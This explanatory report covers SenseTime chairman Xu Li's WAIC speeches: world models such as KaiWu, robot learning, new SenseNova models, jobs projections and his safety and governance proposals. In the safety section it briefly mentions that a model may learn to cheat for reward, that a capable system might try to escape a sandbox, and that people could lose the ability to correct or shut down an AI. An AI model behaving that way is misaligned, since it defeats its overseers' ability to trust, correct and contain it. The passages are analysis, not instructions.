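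Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens and kept most of them in darkness until the experiment began. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked inside a striped drum in a harness. A mechanical linkage carried the other kitten through the same movements in a small gondola. Both saw much the same stripes, but only the active kitten could connect what it saw with its own steps.

The active kittens learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and to avoid the deep side of a "visual cliff", an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The passive kittens learned neither skill in the apparatus, but they passed both tests after two days of moving freely in a lit room.

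The difference was therefore larger than Xu suggested, but it concerned a narrower ability. The experiment showed that kittens learn to guide their movements by sight only if they move themselves. It did not test reasoning or general intelligence. In Xu's second stage, language models became capable of many tasks without a body, which is a counterexample to any broader claim.

The experiment is still relevant to training robots. A robot that only receives recorded video is like the passive kitten, because nothing it does changes what it sees. It needs a real or simulated environment that responds to its actions.

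### World models and the simulation gap

Training robots entirely in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers also use simulations. Engineers traditionally build a simulator by hand, specifying the shapes of objects and the rules for how they move. SenseTime had built one for its early work on autonomous driving. Xu said the company always ran into the "Sim-to-Real gap", the loss of performance when a system moves from the simulation to the real world. A driving system trained only on simulated dry roads, for instance, may brake too late on a wet one.

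A world model is software that takes the current state of a physical scene and an action, then predicts or generates how the scene changes over time. For a car, the input might be the last second of camera footage and a turn of the steering wheel, and the output would be what the cameras see next. The model learns from data how scenes change, so engineers do not have to write a rule for each pattern. It can also produce more varied and realistic scenes than a simulator built by hand.

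A world model may look more like the real world than a traditional simulator does, but because it learns by example, it may break physical rules that the simulator enforces. Xu showed generated videos in which cars passed through each other at an intersection and a white car drove over a black one. A car that trains on such videos could learn that other vehicles are not solid. Xu also said that even the best video models were slow and that their results could be as random as drawing a card.

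### KaiWu and the car cutting in

Xu's proposed solution was KaiWu, a world model built on SenseTime's SenseNova V6.5. He launched it in the speech and said it was meant to obey physical laws, not to make cinematic video.

His main example was a "cut-in", in which a car moves into a narrow space in another lane. Beginners hesitate and experienced drivers take risks. An autonomous car holds up traffic if it is too cautious and may cause a collision if it is too aggressive. Xu also described two autonomous cars that both try to cut in and keep blocking each other. Such moments are rare and dangerous to stage, so companies have little footage of them.

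With KaiWu, a user describes the direction, timing and angle of the manoeuvre in words, and the model generates seven videos of it, one for each camera on the car. The videos must match, so a car that overtakes on the left should leave the rear camera's view and enter the side camera's at the right moment, with the same colour and number plate. If they don't match, the driving system may get the other car's position wrong. The user can also change the weather, light, traffic, road and type of vehicle to turn one rare event into many training examples.

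Xu also showed an interactive version, in which steering, braking and accelerating changed the video in all seven views. He compared it to the racing game *Need for Speed*. This version is closer to the active kitten's experience, because the viewer's actions affect what happens next.

Useful training data needs other drivers to behave realistically, as well as matching views. If the generated drivers always give way, for example, the system will learn that it is safe to push in. Realistic behavior is hard to generate for rare events because the world model has few real examples to learn from, the same shortage that Xu wanted KaiWu to overcome.

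Xu showed demonstrations in the speech but gave no test results. There appears to be no independent test of how well KaiWu follows physical laws or whether its videos make cars drive more safely. In September 2025 SenseTime (2025) announced that the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan had ranked the company first among more than ten Chinese developers of world models. That ranking covered products, applications and the business ecosystem, so it does not replace a technical test. A useful test would be to train one driving system with KaiWu's videos and another without them, then compare how they handle real cut-ins that neither had seen.

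Outsiders may find it easier to test a related model, Kairos 3.0, which the SenseTime subsidiary ACE Robotics announced in December, according to Pandaily's *SenseTime’s ACE Robotics Unveils Three Core Technologies to Accelerate Embodied AI Deployment* (2025). The company presented it as the first open-source world model for commercial use.

### The company forum: Wuneng and SenseNova V6.5

SenseTime held its own forum the next day and launched Wuneng, which combined its existing technology into a platform for robots and other devices. SenseTime (2025) said that SenseFoundry would help robots recognise their surroundings, its driver-assistance software would help them navigate, and SenseNova would let them talk to people. KaiWu would supply training data and could also edit real footage, for example by replacing a saloon car with a cargo van.

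Xu said that combining world models with embodied AI would mark "a shift from tools to agents". SenseTime later repeated the argument from his keynote on a company page about Wuneng, giving the approaching saturation of text data as the reason to move into the physical world.

In one demonstration, a humanoid robot gave a presentation about the film *The Litchi Road* in different tones, including humorous and formal ones. This mainly tested language, the source of intelligence in Xu's second stage. In another, a robot dog followed a garden path and avoided obstacles, which is closer to his third stage. SenseTime did not report how much either robot had learned from its own actions, so neither demonstration tests his main claim.

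SenseNova V6.5, the other main launch, put the multimodal step from the speech into a product. It could reason in images as well as words, so it might draw a diagram halfway through a geometry problem and use it in the next step. SenseTime's researchers first trained the model on a small set of examples of this reasoning that they had written, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the more successful ones.

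SenseTime (2025) described the model's reasoning as "on par with" Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in one part of the announcement, and as better than both in another. It also claimed three times the previous version's performance for the same cost. The company reported that the model runs over 35 per cent faster, which would cut the cost of each answer by about a quarter. The rest of the claimed gain must come from other savings or from how the company measures performance.

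The company also upgraded Raccoon, its office assistant, into an agent that analyses spreadsheets and writes reports. SenseTime said it had more than 10 million users and that the education version had reduced "academic anxiety" by 40 per cent, but it did not describe a study or say how it had measured anxiety. Raccoon would take on "core responsibilities" and ask users to confirm key information.

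### Road safety and Li Qiang's proposal

In the keynote, Xu discussed safety only in connection with traffic. Generated video does improve safety there, since a car can practise a dangerous manoeuvre without putting anyone at risk. But Xu did not discuss what a robot that learns by exploring should be forbidden to try, or who would be responsible if it hurt someone. He called KaiWu's scenes "controllable", meaning that users could choose details such as the weather and the road. In 2024 he had used the idea of controllability more broadly, to say that people need to know where a tool performs badly.

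Other speakers at the conference discussed governance. On the morning of 26 July, China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke about AI as a public good. He called for wide access and for joint innovation and governance, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Hinton, whose work on ImageNet Xu had used to illustrate the first stage, called for an international coalition on AI safety, Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost.

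Li's proposal became an organisation within a year. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The agreement commits the organisation to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) described the organisation as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

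## The 2026 keynote: wide access and safety limits

On 17 July 2026 Xu gave a main-forum speech whose Chinese title means roughly "Boundless Innovation and Bounded Protection: Inclusive and Safe AI Development". By "inclusive" (*puhui*) he meant AI cheap and simple enough for everyone to use. He argued that this would require rules and safety limits as well as better models. A year earlier he had discussed safety only in connection with traffic.

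There is no known transcript of the speech. The fullest account, ITBear's *商汤徐立：无界创新拓展AI边界，有界守护引领普惠向善新征程*, is a rewritten summary on a Chinese technology site. Other news reports quote parts of it.

### From professional tools to public ones

Xu said ordinary people could now get skills that only senior software engineers used to have, according to 东方财富网's *商汤科技徐立：AI真正走向大众不是替代人 而是放大每个人的能力* (2026), a report on the finance site Eastmoney. He saw the same change in video production and in robotics, where machines were moving from single operations to long autonomous tasks.

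One of his examples was a visually impaired person who used AI to make educational material for China's 17 million visually impaired people. The person worked entirely by voice and, Xu said, understood better than others what such users need. This is an example of the long-tail needs he described in his 2020 speech. The free software SenseTime offered in 2020 required a skilled developer, but by 2026 people with such a need could build a solution themselves.

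Xu also said that the Raccoon office assistant had more than 20 million users, about twice the number the company had claimed a year earlier, and that 3 million of them used it each week. The weekly figure is the better measure of use, and it is at most 15 per cent of the total. Xu said the users were shifting from professionals to "super individuals", people who can do with AI what used to take a team. The reported figures do not show this shift because they do not divide users by occupation.

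His other example was "Farewell", a short film that a third-year university student, Li Rang, made with SenseTime's video tools. It had 150 million plays. The film shows that someone outside the industry can now reach a huge audience, but because Xu chose a hit, it is weak evidence of what most users of the same tools achieve.

Xu thought low cost was the key to wide access. In *中国企业投身AI普惠徐立谈让所有人都能用上AI* (2026), remarks published the same day by the state broadcaster's finance channel, 央视财经, he said that disruptive technologies tend to turn into infrastructure and become much cheaper, and that Chinese companies had gone especially far in this direction. But price is only one barrier, since the visually impaired user also needed a tool that worked by voice.

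### Paying for finished tasks

Xu expected AI suppliers to charge by the task instead of by the token, and said that cheaper tasks would spread AI more widely. The change matters most for agents, which may use many tokens and still fail at the task.

Suppose one attempt uses n tokens at a price of p per token and succeeds with probability s. If the customer can recognise a failure and tries again, a finished task costs pn/s on average. At 10 yuan per million tokens, an attempt that uses 200,000 tokens costs 2 yuan. A finished task then costs an average of 4 yuan if half the attempts succeed, and 2.50 yuan if 80 per cent do.

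Charging by the task instead of by the token moves the cost of failed attempts from the customer to the supplier, which gives the supplier a reason to make its agents more reliable. It does not make the work cheaper, since the supplier still has to recover pn/s. Someone must also decide when a task is finished, which is easy for a file conversion but hard for a market report, and the supplier benefits if "finished" is loosely defined.

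SenseTime was still selling tokens as well. SenseTime credited its "first-ever profit", for the first half of 2026, to a combination of models, a "token factory" and an "agent harness", the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. (Xu had already reported a profit for 2017, so he and the company may have used different measures.)

### The jobs figures

Xu conceded that AI would eliminate some jobs, naming process-based work with "systems at both ends", the technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported in *商汤科技董事长徐立：优秀的AI产品不应制造依赖，而是助力成长* (2026). A clerk who copies orders from one program into another does this kind of work. But Xu also cited the World Economic Forum's projection that by 2030, 92 million jobs may disappear and 170 million new ones may appear.

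The figures are real but do not concern AI alone. For its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers and estimated the combined effect of new technology, the green transition, ageing populations, economic pressures and geopolitical tensions. It expected farm work and delivery driving to be among the jobs that grow most in number. It estimated that AI and information processing would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million, a net gain of 2 million, compared with 78 million for all the trends together. It expected robots and autonomous systems to cause a net loss of 5 million.

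Xu seems to have treated the totals as a forecast about AI. He called them "only a very small slice" of what was coming, because AI was developing much faster than that. A second summary, ITBear's *商汤徐立谈AI：创新无界赋能发展，守护有界筑牢安全基石*, attributed all 170 million new jobs to AI, though that may be the site's wording, not his.

The forum's estimate for AI supports Xu's view, but a net gain of 2 million jobs is tiny compared with the 1.2 billion in its data, and a survey of employers' expectations cannot measure a difference that small. The employers also answered in 2024, before agents could do much of the work he was describing. Faster progress could increase both the gains and the losses, so we cannot infer from it which will be larger. The new jobs also may not go to the people who lose theirs. A dismissed clerk, for example, may lack the skills or savings to become a super individual.

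### Three safety proposals

Xu's safety proposals covered products, models and physical limits. IT之家 separately reported his product proposals. The account of the other two comes from ITBear's summary, which gives each one sentence.

Xu said that a good AI product should strengthen people without replacing them, and help them grow without making them dependent. Such a product could prevent a gradual loss of skill. A week after the speech, Wang Meihua (2026), a People's Daily journalist, described a growing worry among teachers that students who leave assignments to AI will lose the ability to think for themselves. A tool that followed Xu's principle might question a student's argument instead of writing the essay. A developer could test such a tool by taking it away after a few months and checking whether its users had improved more than similar people who never had it. The reports of the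 speech mention no such test.

A designer has less power over whether a tool replaces people, because employers decide how many people they need. A tool that lets one illustrator do the work of five strengthens that illustrator, but the employer may dismiss the other four. The principle also doesn't prevent misuse, since a tool that strengthens everyone strengthens fraudsters too.

Xu called for models to be trained on safe data and to check one another. Developers can remove private records, dangerous instructions, and examples planted to corrupt the model. A second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes. If a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the checker misses a tenth of those errors, errors get through in only 0.5 per cent of cases. But models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, so the checker may miss more. If it misses 60 per cent of the errors,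 they get through in 3 per cent of cases.

Checking of this kind catches wrong answers, so it does not prevent the worst cases of misuse, in which the answer is correct. For example, two models may agree on how to break into a hospital's computers. Developers can train a checker to block such requests, but they must first decide what to forbid, and the summary does not cover what Xu would forbid. Clean data does not guarantee good behaviour either, because a model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to cheat if cheating earns a reward.

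The physical limits Xu described were sandboxes and restricted settings. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where a program can act without reaching real files, accounts or machines. A restricted setting might be a fenced area where a robot moves slowly and people may not enter. Both can keep an ordinary mistake from doing much damage. They also partly answer a question Xu left open in 2025, about what a robot that learns by exploring should be allowed to try.

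But agents often need access to systems outside the sandbox to be useful. An agent that pays invoices, for example, must have access to a bank account, and each such permission lets its mistakes have real consequences. The limits also apply only where someone imposes them. SenseTime had already published smaller versions of its newest model for anyone to download, and people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the sandbox.

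The available reports of the speech do not mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Sandboxes are relevant to that danger, but a capable system might try to escape one, which is a different problem from an accident. The reports also do not mention catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, or when a company should hold a model back.

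### Governance, the UN and the Daodejing

Xu called AI governance a global problem and wanted to break down "governance silos", in which countries and industries write their own rules with little coordination. A developer that sells one model in ten countries may have to pass ten sets of tests. Gaps between the rules matter more for safety, because if one country lets a developer release a dangerous model for download, strict rules elsewhere offer much less protection.

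As evidence of SenseTime's own efforts, Xu said the company was working with the United Nations to build an "AI for Humanity Lab", had helped to write a report on global governance, and was cooperating with several countries on ethics and education. He probably meant the AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia, Spain, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) launched on 28 May 2026, according to the office's *News and Resources* (2026). The launch announcement, *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia*, describes the lab as open to collaboration with outside experts and institutions.

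The lab's work fits Xu's complaint about silos. Digital Watch's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* reported that one group would write a paper for UN member states on making countries' rules work together, and that another would study how companies apply governance rules. SenseTime could have contributed to the study of companies, but Digital Watch named no participating company, and the firm's role remains unconfirmed.

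In *Private Sector*, the UN University lists SenseTime among the corporate members of its Global AI Network. On its *Apply for Trial* page, SenseTime says that a UN resource guide on AI strategies includes the company's code of ethics. Neither of these smaller links means that the UN has checked how safe SenseTime's products are.

Xu ended with a line from chapter 11 of the *Daodejing*, a Daoist classic, which roughly means that what is there brings benefit, while what is not there makes a thing useful. The chapter's examples are the hole at the centre of a wheel, the hollow of a clay pot and the empty space in a room. Xu compared models, parameters and applications to the clay, and rules to the hollow. He said people pay attention to the models but need the rules just as much.

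Unlike a hollow, rules need people to write and enforce them, and the comparison doesn't help in choosing between a good rule and a bad one. Zhang Wang, who chairs SenseTime's ethics committee, had made a similar case more plainly in the company brochure *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025). Zhang called governance more than an added constraint, describing it as part of the company's strategy and daily work and a foundation of its competitiveness and brand.

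Xu summed up his aim as AI that people can use, that works well and that they dare to use. Whether people dare to use a product depends on their trust in it, which can rise without the product becoming safer. An outside test would help users tell whether the product is safer, but the accounts of the speech do not mention one.

### Xi Jinping's address

China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke at the opening ceremony the same day. His address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), overlapped with Xu's speech on wide access, international cooperation and the role of the UN. Xi went further than Xu on danger, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". He also wanted governments to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

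Some of the difference comes from their positions. A president can propose laws and emergency systems, while the head of a company can more easily promise to change its products. But developers are the first to find out what a new model can do, and an early warning system would depend on what they report. Xu's known proposals do not include a duty to report dangerous abilities.

Xu praised Xi's address in an interview for Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). He said Xi's points about openness and solidarity had strengthened his confidence in inclusive AI. The published quotation does not mention Xi's point about security and control, although the newspaper may have cut Xu's answer.

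Specialists on Chinese technology policy largely agreed that Xi's language was new but were less sure what it meant. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She cautioned that "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She thought it unclear whether China's leaders shared many safety researchers' worry that an AI system might pursue aims its developers never intended.

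Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in the same forum that Beijing was taking the safety of foundation models more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier. She wrote that, for now, China concentrated on the safety of applications and placed modest demands on the models. Xu's speech fits that description fairly well, because his proposals on products and physical settings concern how people use AI, and only the one on data and cross-checking concerns how developers build it.

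Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended smaller forums on AI agents at the conference, where speakers asked whether an agent should be legally liable and whether humanoid robots should have lifelong identity numbers. For another forum, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University prepared a report on changing risks in an age of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

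### The company forum: SenseNova U1 Pro and the Galaxy Plan

At its own forum on 18 July, SenseTime launched SenseNova U1 Pro, a multimodal model for long tasks that end in a finished product, such as a poster, a slide presentation or a film storyboard. Xu said there that AI had moved from making attractive pictures to making controllable ones, and was now reaching "system-level delivery", according to the Securities Times (证券时报) report *商汤科技董事长兼CEO徐立：好的AI产品既扩展人的能力 更促进成长*. The model would plan, produce, check and correct the work.

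Xu repeated at this forum that good products help people grow. That principle is hard to apply to a model that delivers a whole poster. The model lets someone who could never design a poster make one, but a junior designer who hands over every step gets less practice.

U1 Pro belongs to a family of models that both understand and generate images. Most multimodal systems split this work between several parts. A visual encoder turns a picture into numbers that a language model can use, and a separate generator draws the new picture, often from a compressed code. Detail can get lost each time one part passes its output to the next. If a user asks to turn one bar in a chart red, the language model may pass on a description that leaves out the exact height of the other bars, and the generator may redraw them at the wrong height.

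SenseTime explained its alternative, an architecture called NEO-unify, when it released the smaller U1 Lite models. NEO-unify removes the visual encoder and the component that compresses images. A single model takes in text and images in a shared numerical form and produces both. It can still use the details of the original chart when it draws the new one. It can also alternate between words and pictures, as in a recipe with an illustration for each step.

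The company said U1 Lite matched some larger commercial models on tests the company chose itself. The Securities Times said U1 Pro uses the same unified approach and is comparable to OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 at producing complex images. U1 Pro can also produce images in 8K resolution, or about 33 million pixels. A model that handles images in squares of 32 by 32 pixels would have to make 32,400 squares fit together in each 8K image. High resolution keeps small text in a chart sharp but does not ensure that the chart's numbers are correct.

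SenseTime's other launch was for the chips to run such models. *WAIC 2026 showcases AI's growing real-world applications* (羊城晚报, Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reported that the company and nearly 20 Chinese chip firms had started a "Galaxy Plan" to build five computing clusters, each with about 10,000 processor cards. *Lin-gang companies showcase latest innovations at WAIC* (Lin-gang Special Area, 2026) confirmed the plan and the number of partners. US restrictions give SenseTime a strong reason to use domestic chips, and cheaper computing would serve Xu's aim of wide access.

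Much of the work is in software, because developers have written most AI programs for Nvidia's processors and each Chinese chipmaker has its own instructions and tools. Engineers must therefore adapt a model to every type of chip. If a cluster mixes chips, the fast ones also have to wait for the slowest, because in the usual method of training all the processors finish a step before any of them starts the next. The two reports do not give a completion date or specify whether each cluster will combine different makes of chip.
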